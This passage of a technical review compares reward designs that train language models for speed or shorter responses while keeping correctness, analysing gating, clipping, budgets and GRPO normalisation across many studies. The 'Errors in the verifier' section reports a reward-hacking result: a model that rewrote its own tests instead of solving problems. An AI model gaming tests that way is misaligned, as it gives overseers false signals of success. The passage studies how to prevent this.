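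Giving correctness a larger share of the continuous reward did not help in this experiment, where speed already counted only for correct programs. Raising the minimum reward for a correct program from 0 to 0.5 widened the gap between the slowest correct program and a wrong one from 1 to 1.5, but correctness did not improve and most of the gain in speed disappeared. Chambon and colleagues think the continuous rewards did worse on speed than a yes-or-no threshold because they pass on small timing errors that the threshold partly filters out.

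Rewarding speed only when a program is correct can still reduce correctness if the speed signal is poor. In another run, only correct programs earned a speed reward, which was based on their raw running time on the larger tests, without comparison to human solutions. Correctness fell from 46.9% to 43.1%, and p₃₀ rose only to 10.9%.

The damage from an additive reward also varies with the model. For CWM 32B, a stronger code model from Meta, the binary additive reward gave 68.3% correctness and a p₃₀ of 31.0%, compared with 70.2% and 30.9% for the collapsed reward. CWM may be less affected because it solves about 70% of these problems, so it produces fewer wrong responses that can earn a reward for speed alone.

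### Whether correctness survived

Chambon and colleagues conclude that their best rewards preserve correctness, but this depends on the baseline. Their standard RLVR run used only the original tests, while the runs that reward speed also used added tests. Better tests improve correctness by themselves, because they reject faulty programs that the original tests accept. The fair baseline is therefore a correctness-only reward with the same added tests.

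The table gives the larger models' results, again with rank as the speed signal. "Bucketed" means the reward depends on which of several bands the rank falls into. The last column gives correctness on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems.

| Model and reward | Correct (p₁₀₀) | Correct and fast (p₃₀) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, original tests | 54.8% | 9.4% | 52.7% |
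| Qwen 2.5 32B, added tests | 60.0% | 14.2% | 51.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, collapsed | 55.7% | 24.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, two-gate bucketed | 59.6% | 21.8% | 52.4% |
| CWM 32B, original tests | 69.8% | 13.7% | 56.4% |
| CWM 32B, added tests | 71.5% | 17.1% | 55.2% |
| CWM 32B, collapsed | 70.2% | 30.9% | 53.9% |
| CWM 32B, two-gate bucketed | 70.1% | 28.0% | 53.8% |

On Qwen 2.5 32B, the collapsed reward lowers correctness by 4.3 points relative to the control with the same tests, although it appears to improve correctness by 0.9 points when compared with standard RLVR. The two-gate reward loses only 0.4 points against the control and still raises p₃₀ by more than half. LiveCodeBench shows the same pattern, with the collapsed reward 2.8 points below the control and the two-gate reward 0.5 above it. On CWM, the two rewards lose about the same amount, 1.3 and 1.4 points.

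Chambon and colleagues do not give a margin of error for Qwen 2.5 32B. If its runs vary about as much as the other two models' runs, its 4.3-point loss is too large to be chance on this set of problems. The loss is less certain to recur on new problems, since the choice of 302 test problems alone adds a margin of about ±4.3 points to a single CWM score.

A different speed signal reduced Qwen 2.5 32B's correctness much more. It required a program to finish within a time limit on at least 90% of the larger tests that typical human solutions complete in under two seconds. With the collapsed reward, correctness fell to 48.2%, nearly 12 points below the control. In the same setting, the 7B model lost no correctness and CWM lost one point, so a trial on a small model would not have revealed the problem.

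Chambon and colleagues attribute part of the decline on LiveCodeBench to its hardest problems, where finding any solution may compete with finding a fast one. They add that their scoring there has no time limit, which favours slow programs. With the collapsed reward, CWM solved problems less reliably on a single attempt than under standard RLVR, but the share it solved at least once in ten attempts was nearly the same (65.6% versus 66.3%).

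### Lowering the weight or adding a gate

If training improves efficiency at the expense of correctness, a developer might first reduce the weight on the efficiency reward. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared this with a gate, which gives a response the efficiency reward only if it is also correct. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. The weight on the length reward was 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

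The table shows their results on the 2024 AIME with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately before adding them. "Too long" is the share of responses above 4,000 tokens. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of responses.

| Length weight | Accuracy, no gate | Too long, no gate | Accuracy, gated | Too long, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
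| 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Halving the weight had little effect. Without a gate, the model stayed below its original accuracy at every weight and kept nearly all its responses short. Adding the gate at full weight raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Some of that increase is expected, because a gated reward does nothing to shorten wrong answers.

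Liu and colleagues say the weight has little effect because the model first learns to stay under 4,000 tokens, which is much easier than solving an AIME problem. In ungated runs with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. With the gate, the 7B model's correctness fell only slightly at the start and then recovered.

Their results with ordinary GRPO also show that ranking every correct answer above every wrong one has little effect by itself. At a weight of 1, a short wrong answer and a long correct answer both earn 1. At 0.5, the wrong answer earns 0.5 and the correct one still earns 1, so every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. Lowering the weight this way raised AIME accuracy only from 50.2% to 52.1%, and the share of overlong responses barely changed, from 2.1% to 2.3%.

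The gate helped less under GRPO than under GDPO. Under GRPO at full weight, it raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the untrained model, and 29.2% of responses were too long. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks stayed at 68.3% under GRPO, while under GDPO the gate raised it from 68.8% to 70.4%. The five-benchmark average measures the size of the effect more reliably than the AIME, which has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

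Other experiments show that a gated penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues tested a reward that Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025, which penalizes only correct responses. On MATH500, a set of fairly easy problems, plain GRPO scored 87.2%. With the gated penalty, accuracy fell to 60.5% at a coefficient of 0.2, and to 76.0% even at 0.01, where a correct response always earns at least 0.99. The penalty did no harm on the harder AIME problems.

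Li and colleagues trace the failure to the way the penalty divides each response's deviation from the group's average length by the standard deviation of the lengths. On an easy problem, the responses are nearly equal in length, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. GRPO can magnify the resulting differences again when every response in the group is correct. In one example, the trained model was asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote one line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

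### Partly correct answers

Gating and multiplication are equivalent only if correctness is 0 or 1. With graded rewards, a developer has to decide how correct an answer must be before efficiency counts. Liu and colleagues describe the general form of a hard gate, in which the secondary reward counts only once the main reward reaches a threshold. Li and colleagues tried several such thresholds on open-ended tasks scored by a reward model. Models trained with any of these thresholds performed worse than with plain GRPO and gave shorter responses than the original model. Li and colleagues attribute this to the sudden jump in reward at the threshold. Their multiplicative reward, in which the effect of length grows smoothly with quality, matched plain GRPO.

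*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models with reinforcement learning, also recommends a smooth gate. It measures correctness with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between an answer and the reference, and sets

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (other terms),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with e here the base of natural logarithms. The other terms reward the use of evidence and charge for cost and redundancy. The multiplier on them is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1.

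With this gate, a completely wrong answer earns nothing from the other terms, but a partly correct answer can still use them to make up for lost correctness, contrary to the guide's claim that the model can no longer make this trade. If the other terms add up to 1, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 earns 0.81, while an answer with an F1 of 0.8 and nothing from the other terms earns 0.80. A smooth gate avoids the jump at a threshold, but it lets efficiency compensate for small losses of correctness whenever correctness is above zero.

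### Errors in the verifier

A gate relies entirely on the verifier's decision, so if the verifier accepts a faulty response, the reward also credits that response for its efficiency. Suppose a correct solution to a programming problem has an efficiency of 0.3, while a faulty shortcut that passes weak tests has an efficiency of 0.9. A correctness-only reward gives both 1. The two-gate reward with a = 0 gives the correct solution 0.3 and the shortcut 0.9, so training now favours the shortcut. Good tests therefore matter more once the reward includes speed. Chambon and colleagues generated about 430,000 additional correctness tests for their problems before they trained on speed.

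Model-based verifiers add another difficulty. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains search agents and rewards tool calls, up to 30 per task, to encourage more searching. It multiplies this bonus by an accuracy score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 from a language model acting as judge, so searches that lead to a wrong answer earn no bonus. But an answer that the judge rates "minimally correct" already earns part of the bonus, so a lenient judge would reward extra searching on poor answers.

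Damani and colleagues tested a multiplicative reward with a verifier that the model could cheat. In their task, Countdown-Code, the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can pass by rewriting the test. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the trained model's outputs from example solutions. The reward is the verifier's result multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is one of the examples.

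When Damani and colleagues used the verifier's reward alone, the model soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the tests instead. When they multiplied that reward by the discriminator's score, the model cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Adding the two signals instead changed performance substantially. This makes sense if the discriminator recognizes cheating and scores it near 0, since a cheating response then earns about 1 under addition and about 0 under multiplication.

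Multiplication helps here because either score can cancel the other, so a low score from the discriminator overrides a pass from the verifier. This benefit is separate from that of putting correctness first. In the same study's bug-fixing task, where the model could not edit the tests, adding and multiplying the scores gave similar results. An efficiency score is unlikely to provide the same protection, since rewriting a test takes fewer tokens than solving the problem and would earn a high score. The discriminator could recognize cheating because most of its examples were honest, although about 10% involved cheating.

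### Groups without a signal

Strict gates also leave more groups without a signal, because every response in the group earns the same reward. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time and one in five of its correct solutions is fast. With 16 samples per group, 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, of groups earn nothing under a correctness-only reward. The collapsed reward requires a response to be both correct and fast, which happens 2% of the time, so 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, of groups earn nothing. The two-gate reward still distinguishes slow correct solutions from wrong ones, so it keeps a signal in most of the groups where the collapsed reward has none. This may be why the two-gate reward preserved more correctness on Qwen 2.5 32B.

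Chambon and colleagues found that binary speed rewards left 40% to 50% of groups on Qwen 2.5 7B without a signal early in training. Over the whole run, training skipped 25% of batches under standard RLVR, 28% with the added tests, and 32% with the collapsed top-30% reward. They responded by sampling more solutions per problem and using larger training batches. The larger batches alone improved correctness by a relative 10% to 25%.

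The strictest rewards failed despite these measures. One version set each test's time limit at the 30th percentile of human times on that test. Different people's solutions were fastest on different tests, so few programs could meet all the limits. Chambon and colleagues stopped this run after 5,000 steps because too many groups had no signal. Correctness was then 31.0%, compared with 40.9% at the same point for a reward based on overall rank.

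A speed requirement can also restore a signal in groups where every response is correct, by separating fast solutions from slow ones. On CWM, which reliably solves many of the training problems, the collapsed reward reduced the number of skipped batches by about 10%.

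## Budgets, clipping and limits on the penalty

When a length penalty is gated on correctness, it reduces the reward only for correct responses. The size of the penalty depends on the length at which it starts and how it grows beyond that length. These choices also determine the point at which shortening a response no longer increases its reward.

### Cost shapes

Let L be the length of a response in tokens and B the budget. A linear penalty, (L − B)/B, is negative below the budget, so it rewards a response for each token under B. Clipping the penalty to max(0, (L − B)/B) makes it zero within the budget, so it penalizes only the excess tokens.

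*DAPO* (2025), an openly released training recipe for reasoning models, phases in its length penalty gradually. The penalty is zero for responses up to 16,384 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at the maximum length of 20,480 tokens.

Truncation is harsher because a correct response earns nothing if it exceeds the length limit. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) defines the reward as 1 for a correct response within the limit and 0 otherwise. This is the collapsed reward with length in place of speed.

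The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company Cursor, describes a curve that flattens with length:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)).

The parameters k and q set the curvature, and x is a weighted sum of several kinds of tokens, tool calls and turns. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a smaller coding agent, combines flattening with clipping. Its penalty for a successful attempt is zero up to the budget B and proportional to ln(L/B) above it.

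The table compares these costs for a correct response, before any coefficient is applied, with a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000. The ramp again covers the last fifth. The flattening curve uses x = L/2,000 and the illustrative values k = 1 and q = 2, which simplify its formula to x/(1 + x).

| Shape | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | Pressure to shorten stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
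| Linear | −0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | No length |
| Clipped | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2,000 tokens |
| Soft ramp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3,200 tokens |
| Truncation at the budget | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 tokens |
| Flattening | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | No length |
| Clipped and flattening | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 2,000 tokens |

With a fixed coefficient, the budget B in the linear cost (L − B)/B only sets the penalty per token. The cost equals L/B − 1, and GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the −1 drops out of the advantages. A 500-token response would therefore still get a higher advantage if it were shorter, even if it is already within the budget.

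If the soft ramp began at 2,000 tokens, it would be identical to the clipped cost in this example. *DAPO* starts the ramp late because it uses it to stabilize training. By default, a response that exceeds the maximum length is penalized even if its reasoning is sound, which makes the training signal noisy. Ignoring such responses in the update raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%, and later adding the ramp raised it from 38% to 41%. *DAPO* scores correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, so a correct answer at the maximum length earns 0 after the penalty, which is still more than any wrong answer earns. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a similar ramp with an adjustable coefficient.

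Truncation gives a 3,000-token response no advantage over a 4,000-token one. If every response to a problem exceeds the limit, the model learns nothing from that problem.

With the flattening curve, each extra token adds less to the penalty as the response gets longer. Going from 2,000 to 3,000 tokens adds 0.10, and going from 3,000 to 4,000 adds 0.07. Cursor reasons that users notice extra effort more on an easy request than on one that takes hundreds of tool calls. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says the model learned to make several tool calls in parallel because of such penalties, but it does not compare accuracy across penalty shapes.

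Flattening also helps put correctness first, because if q is above 1, the cost can never exceed 1/(k(q − 1)), however long the response. In the example that limit is 1, so any coefficient below 1 keeps every correct response above every wrong one, even for a quantity with no maximum, such as running time. The drawback is that the model is still rewarded for shortening responses that are already short. Cutting a 500-token solution to 200 tokens lowers its cost from 0.20 to 0.09, which could encourage a model to drop steps it needs.

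### Why *LACONIC* dropped the linear cost

In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep their average response length within a budget. They first used the linear cost with a coefficient that was adjusted automatically during training. Whenever the coefficient was positive, the cost rewarded shortening every response, including those already within the budget.

They tested the linear and clipped costs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, with a budget of 550 tokens. Under the linear cost, the average response fell below 10 tokens, too short for any meaningful solution, and training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered, and its final accuracy over four benchmarks was 37.2% with 576 tokens per response. Under the clipped cost, training was stable and the model reached the same accuracy with 566 tokens per response.

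On DeepScaleR-1.5B, with a budget of 1,500, the linear cost again caused an early collapse, and this time the final models differed:

| Training | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Linear cost | 47.4% | 3,281 |
| Clipped cost | 48.3% | 2,119 |

The linear cost pushed harder towards short responses but ended with longer ones. This is probably because the coefficient falls when the average length is below the budget, so the collapse switched the penalty off.

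*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) reports a more severe failure, in which accuracy fell to zero and the outputs became truncated and degenerate. This happened in both of its comparison runs, which rewarded a correct answer with 2 or 5 and subtracted the response's length divided by the maximum length, a penalty of at most 1. With a reward of 5, the penalty could remove at most a fifth of what a correct answer earned, so a large margin between correct and wrong responses did not prevent the collapse. As in *OrderGrad*, one possible cause is the groups in which every answer is wrong, where the ranking depends only on length.

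*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* concludes that hard limits work better than penalties, but it tested a linear penalty, so its result is little evidence of how a clipped one would compare.

Linear costs sometimes work. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) subtracted 0.5 × length/maximum length from the reward when training a 7-billion-parameter model on Flawed Fictions, a task with two possible answers. The paper reports that the penalty balanced accuracy and length "surprisingly well", and suggests that it may suit such tasks better than long-form writing, where a short output is less likely to be adequate.

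### The ceiling on the coefficient

Clipping the cost does not by itself keep correct responses ahead, because a large enough coefficient can still make a long correct response worth less than a short wrong one. *LACONIC* derives a ceiling from the worst case, a correct response of the maximum length, Lmax. It earns 1 − λ(Lmax − B)/B, while the best wrong response stays within the budget and earns 0. The order therefore holds for all responses if

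λ < B/(Lmax − B).

This is the earlier bound, λ < 1/C, with (Lmax − B)/B as the highest cost C.

For a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is 2,000/2,000 = 1:

| Response | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, up to 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, up to 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

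*LACONIC* allows λ to reach the ceiling, where a correct response of maximum length only ties with a wrong one, so λ must stay strictly below the ceiling to guarantee that the correct response scores higher. With a budget of 1,500 and a maximum length of about 4,000, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.6, but most of the runs that varied the step size capped λ at 0.3. With that cap, a correct response of maximum length earns at least 0.5.

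With the linear cost, λ needs a lower ceiling. A wrong response of almost no length earns a bonus of nearly λ, so the condition becomes 1 − λ(Lmax − B)/B > λ, or λ < B/Lmax. In the example, that ceiling is 0.5, half the ceiling for the clipped cost. Tighter budgets also lower the ceiling. With the clipped cost and the same maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is 0.33 for a budget of 1,000 and 0.14 for a budget of 500.

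Keeping the coefficient below the ceiling preserves only the order of individual responses, so the reward can still favour a less accurate policy. *LACONIC* reports that a fixed λ of 0.05, with a clipped cost and a budget of 1,000 tokens, lowered accuracy on the four benchmarks from 48.4% to 41.5%, although the ceiling in that setting is about 0.33.

### Three uses of clipping

*LACONIC* clips three different quantities, and only two of them belong to the reward.

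| Operation | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping the cost | The cost is max(0, (L − B)/B) | Exempts responses within the budget |
| Capping the coefficient | λ stays at or below B/(Lmax − B) | Limits the price of excess tokens |
| Clipping the probability ratio | New probability/old probability counts only between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | Limits how far one update moves a token's probability |

Ratio clipping comes from PPO and GRPO, and developers use it with or without a length penalty. If the reward favours short wrong answers, clipping makes the model move towards them in smaller steps but cannot correct the reward.

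Clipping the probability ratio can affect length indirectly because it restrains rare tokens more than common ones. *DAPO* gives an example with ε = 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 in one update, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. *DAPO* raises only the upper bound, from 1.2 to 1.28, to give rare tokens more room to grow. It keeps the lower bound at 0.8 because loosening it could push the probability of some tokens to zero.

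### Truncation and the optimiser

*DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) argues that the optimiser matters more than the shape of the penalty. It uses plain truncation, which stops generation at 4,000 tokens and gives unfinished responses a reward of 0. Earlier attempts at truncation often reduced accuracy, which the paper attributes to three problems in the optimisation.

Cutting responses off at 4,000 tokens instead of 16,000 made the advantages noisier, raising their average variance within a group from 0.29 to 0.40. Normalizing advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, instead of each group's as in GRPO, improved accuracy on the AIME by about 3 points at roughly the same response length.

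Ratio clipping can also reduce variety. It affected only about 1% of tokens, but these included words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which models often use to change their line of reasoning. The team raised the upper bound on the ratio to 1.28, as in DAPO, so that updates could make such words more likely.

Truncation also leaves many groups without a signal. At the start of training, all 16 responses earned 0 on nearly half the problems, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were correct on nearly 40% of the problems. The team discards both kinds of group and samples new problems until the batch is full.

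Without this resampling, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, although shortening them below 4,000 earned no extra reward. The team attributes this to training that had concentrated on easy problems with short solutions. With resampling, responses first became shorter and then grew again to use the available budget. A model can therefore keep shortening its responses below the length at which the penalty stops applying.

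The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, and mean response length, before and after training. The Nemotron run used a 6,000-token limit and an upper ratio bound of 1.36.

| Model | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7% → 56.7% | 29.8% → 34.4% | 10,499 → 2,466 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0% → 69.7% | 55.4% → 55.6% | 7,747 → 2,405 |
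| Nemotron-8B | 73.4% → 73.4% | 66.4% → 63.5% | 5,996 → 2,735 |

These results show that a crude penalty can remove most of a response without lowering average accuracy below its level before this training. The same training without a length limit might have improved accuracy more, so the penalty may still have reduced accuracy.

The Nemotron model's drop in AIME accuracy also shows that the improved optimiser does not preserve correctness on every benchmark. The team attributes the drop to public training data that is too easy for such a strong model. They brought AIME accuracy back to 66.7% by selecting the largest weight changes, scaling them down and adding them to the original model. The resulting model averaged 3,237 tokens per response across the five benchmarks.

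To test whether the penalty's shape matters, *DLER* trained the 7B model using the new optimiser with each of four penalties (truncation, a cosine-shaped penalty, and the published designs L1-Max and Laser), all with a target of 4,000 tokens. The penalties produced different compromises between accuracy and length, but no design was better on both. Laser with the new optimiser was more accurate than the original Laser models at a similar or shorter length. The paper concludes that changing the penalty's shape only trades accuracy against length, and that the optimiser determines which combinations of the two are achievable.

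This is good evidence that the optimiser matters, but weaker evidence that the shape of the penalty doesn't. The comparison covers one model and one target length, and all four penalties aim at a target. It also leaves out the linear cost under which training collapsed in *LACONIC*. That training used GRPO-style updates, so DLER's optimiser might have prevented the collapse. Training with the linear cost and DLER's optimiser together would help test this.

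Truncation has a practical advantage over the other three penalties because generation stops at the limit, so training uses no compute on tokens beyond it.

### Budgets from the group's own answers

A fixed budget can be more than enough for an easy problem but too small for a hard one. *HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate budget for each group, equal to the median length of its correct responses. Hard problems usually need longer solutions, so they receive larger budgets.

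A correct response of length n, below the budget b, earns

min(1, cos(πn/2b) + λ),

with λ = 0.8. In this formula, a larger λ raises the reward and so weakens the penalty below the budget. All other responses earn 0, including correct ones at or above the budget. Zheng and colleagues describe the method as strictly putting correctness first and length second, but a correct response over the budget earns exactly as much as a wrong one.

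Suppose a group contains four correct responses, of 500, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and two wrong ones. The median correct length is 2,500 tokens, so the two correct responses below it get a reward of 1 and the other four responses get 0. The correct 3,000-token response therefore gets an advantage of −0.71, the same as a wrong response.

At least half of the correct responses in every group receive a reward of 0, because no more than half can be shorter than the median. If only one response is correct, its own length is the median, so it also receives 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. This affects hard problems most. With ten responses per group, as in these experiments, and a 10% chance of success, 65% of groups contain at least one correct response, but only 26% contain at least two, the minimum for any of them to receive a nonzero reward.

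The cosine also softens the penalty less than Zheng and colleagues suggest. With λ at 0.8, the reward stays at 1 until about 87% of the budget, falls to 0.8 just below the budget and then drops to 0. With λ at 1, the cosine has no effect, and the reward is equivalent to truncation at the median.

The method nevertheless shortened responses with little loss of average accuracy over five benchmarks:

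| Model | Accuracy | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.8% → 82.8% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.2% → 85.5% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.2% → 88.1% | 19% |

These models were already accurate, so most groups probably contained several correct responses. Training was also very short. The budget falls as responses get shorter, so the reward continues to favor shorter responses as long as correct responses differ in length. The 9B model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME held until step 16 and dropped sharply after step 20, so Zheng and colleagues stop at around steps 16 to 20. The final response length therefore depends more on when training stops than on the reward.

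With λ at 1 in both cases, a fixed budget of 12,000 tokens cut tokens by only 12% and scored 82.1%, while the median budget cut them by 43% and scored 81.2%. Many responses already met the fixed budget, so training did not push the model to shorten them further.

Zheng and colleagues also tried adding the correctness and length rewards, so that a correct response that exceeds the budget earns 1 instead of 0. The sum ranks every correct response above every wrong one, but it scored 80.8%, compared with 82.8% for the product. The difference may be due to chance. Scores were 79.8% with λ at 0.4, 82.8% at 0.8 and 81.2% at 1, with no consistent trend.

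The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more cautious use of group budgets. Its model predicts what a shopper will search for next, a task with many acceptable answers and no strict verifier. Each answer instead gets a quality score between 0 and 1, and it qualifies if the score passes a threshold and the answer passes a set of format checks. The budget is a low quantile of the reasoning lengths of the group's qualified answers, kept between a minimum and a maximum.

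A qualified answer with quality Q and excess cost C earns Q × exp(−λC), but never less than a floor, τ. C is zero below the budget and capped above it. An unqualified answer normally earns its own quality score, and one that fails the format checks earns −1. If τ is at least as high as the qualification threshold, excess length cannot put a qualified answer below an unqualified one. The length penalty applies only when at least two qualified answers differ meaningfully in length, so a lone qualified answer keeps its full reward. The minimum budget also limits how far the penalty can shorten answers, which HMPO's median does not.

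The report compares several rewards from the same starting model:

| Reward | Quality | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 73.2% | 62 |
| Length penalty on every answer | 64.8% | 0 |
| Qualified answers only, fixed budget | 74.0% | 42 |
| Qualified answers only, group budget | 75.2% | 24 |

Penalizing every answer made the model stop reasoning. The fixed-budget version restored quality, but it introduced the gate and the clipped cost together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Replacing the fixed budget with a group budget cut reasoning by a further 43% and slightly improved quality. The full method, which adds the floor, the exponential discount and a self-adjusting coefficient, reached 78.6% with a median of 14 tokens. The evaluator that helps set the training reward also contributes to these quality scores, so part of the improvement may come from the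 model learning that evaluator's preferences.

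## How group normalisation magnifies or reverses a penalty

GRPO turns rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The subtraction determines whether an update makes a response more or less likely, so a penalty that only reduces the reward for a correct answer can still make that answer less likely. Because the division scales the update, a tiny penalty can have as much effect as a large one.

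### When every response is correct

Suppose every response in a group is correct and earns 1 − λc, where c is its cost. The mean reward is 1 − λ × (mean c) and the standard deviation is λ × (std c), so the advantage is

A = −λ(c − mean c) / (λ × std c) = −(c − mean c) / std c.

The coefficient cancels, so a λ of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a λ of 1. The overall scale of the cost differences cancels too. In the earlier group of six correct responses, five had a cost of 0.2 and one had a cost of 0.9, and the one with the higher cost had an advantage of −2.24. It would have the same advantage if its cost were 0.201.

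The small constant ε that many implementations add to the standard deviation limits the effect. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the advantage with this constant and find that λ stops mattering once λ × std c is much larger than ε. For the same six responses and an ε of 0.0001:

| λ | Reward of the five cheap responses | Reward of the expensive one | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
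| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.991 | −2.15 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99998 | 0.99991 | −0.46 |

Cutting the coefficient to a hundredth weakens the push by only 4%.

Ignoring ε, dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same total weight, because the squared advantages average 1. A group of six correct solutions that differ by a few tokens therefore counts as much in the update as a group with three right answers and three wrong ones. All-correct groups become more common as accuracy improves, so the pressure to shorten responses grows even though λ stays fixed. With 16 responses per problem, 19% of groups are entirely correct at 90% accuracy, 44% at 95% and 85% at 99%.

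Experiments support this in part. Li and colleagues tested Arora and Zanette's gated penalty with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.2. Despite the twentyfold difference, average response length on MATH500 barely changed, at 1,349 and 1,265 tokens respectively, against 5,788 under plain GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, the larger coefficient gave slightly longer responses. However, accuracy on MATH500 was 15.5 points lower with the larger coefficient, so the coefficient still had an effect.

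The penalty coefficient λ still affects training in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, because the gap between right and wrong dominates the standard deviation there and λ no longer cancels. Under GRPO, Chang and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.0002 per redundant token improved accuracy by 4.0% more than a coefficient of 0.0005, and shortened responses by 4.4% less.

If all-correct groups cause much of the shortening, accuracy should fall most on easy problems. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models using GRPO with a linear penalty on correct answers. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, one model went from 1,683 tokens to 421 and from 81.2% to 76.1% accuracy. The other went from 1,700 tokens to 224 and from 86.9% to 77.2%. Both models lost more accuracy on GSM8K than on any of the three harder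 benchmarks. These results suggest that a fixed coefficient is too harsh on easy problems. Peng and colleagues argue that it is too lenient on them, but their analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation. They do not report how many training groups were all correct, so the link to the cancellation is plausible but unmeasured.

### When every response is wrong

If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, an all-wrong group has rewards of −λc and the same advantages as before. Suppose the model fails a hard problem six times, writing 8,000 tokens in each of five attempts and giving up after 200 in the sixth. The sixth attempt gets an advantage of +2.24, the same as the only correct answer in a group of six would get.

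Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that, in a group of two, wrong answers of different lengths get advantages of +1 and −1, however small the penalty coefficient. They also say that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge, but this contradicts their proof. The advantages are +1 and −1 whether the answers have 1,000 and 8,000 tokens or 1,000 and 1,001. The problem is that they do not shrink as the lengths converge. In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for 16 responses.

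They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, for 1,200 steps with 16 responses per group. Correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and wrong answers had a length term with weight β. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH500 with 5,553 tokens per response. At the end it scored:

| β | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, another run | 59.6% | 591 |
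| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Every run with a positive β collapsed, even at 0.01. Lee and colleagues conclude that a continuous length signal on wrong answers is dangerous at any strength. But one of the two runs without such a signal also collapsed, which weakens the table's evidence for this conclusion. Lee and colleagues attribute that collapse to the bonus on correct answers, which the division can magnify in the same way.

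The printed formula also conflicts with the analysis. It sets the reward for a wrong answer to −β(1 − length/maximum), which penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, while the analysis assumes the opposite. The timing of the drop in scores fits the printed formula. At step 600, the run with β = 0.10 still scored 87.6%, while the run with β = 0.01 had fallen to 76.0%, as one would expect if a larger β slowed the shortening of answers.

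A clearer case is the run in which Lee and colleagues subtracted 0.3 × length/maximum from the reward for every response, right or wrong. Its score fell from 86.8% at step 400 to 68.0% at the end, while its response length fell from 3,279 tokens to 561. By then it solved none of the problems on the 2025 AIME. The two runs with β at 0 penalised correct answers at the same rate, and one of them did not collapse, which is weak support for gating. Across all their runs, Lee and colleagues count collapses in all eight with a continuous length signal on wrong answers and in one of the six without. But one of the rewards in the first count gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of its length.

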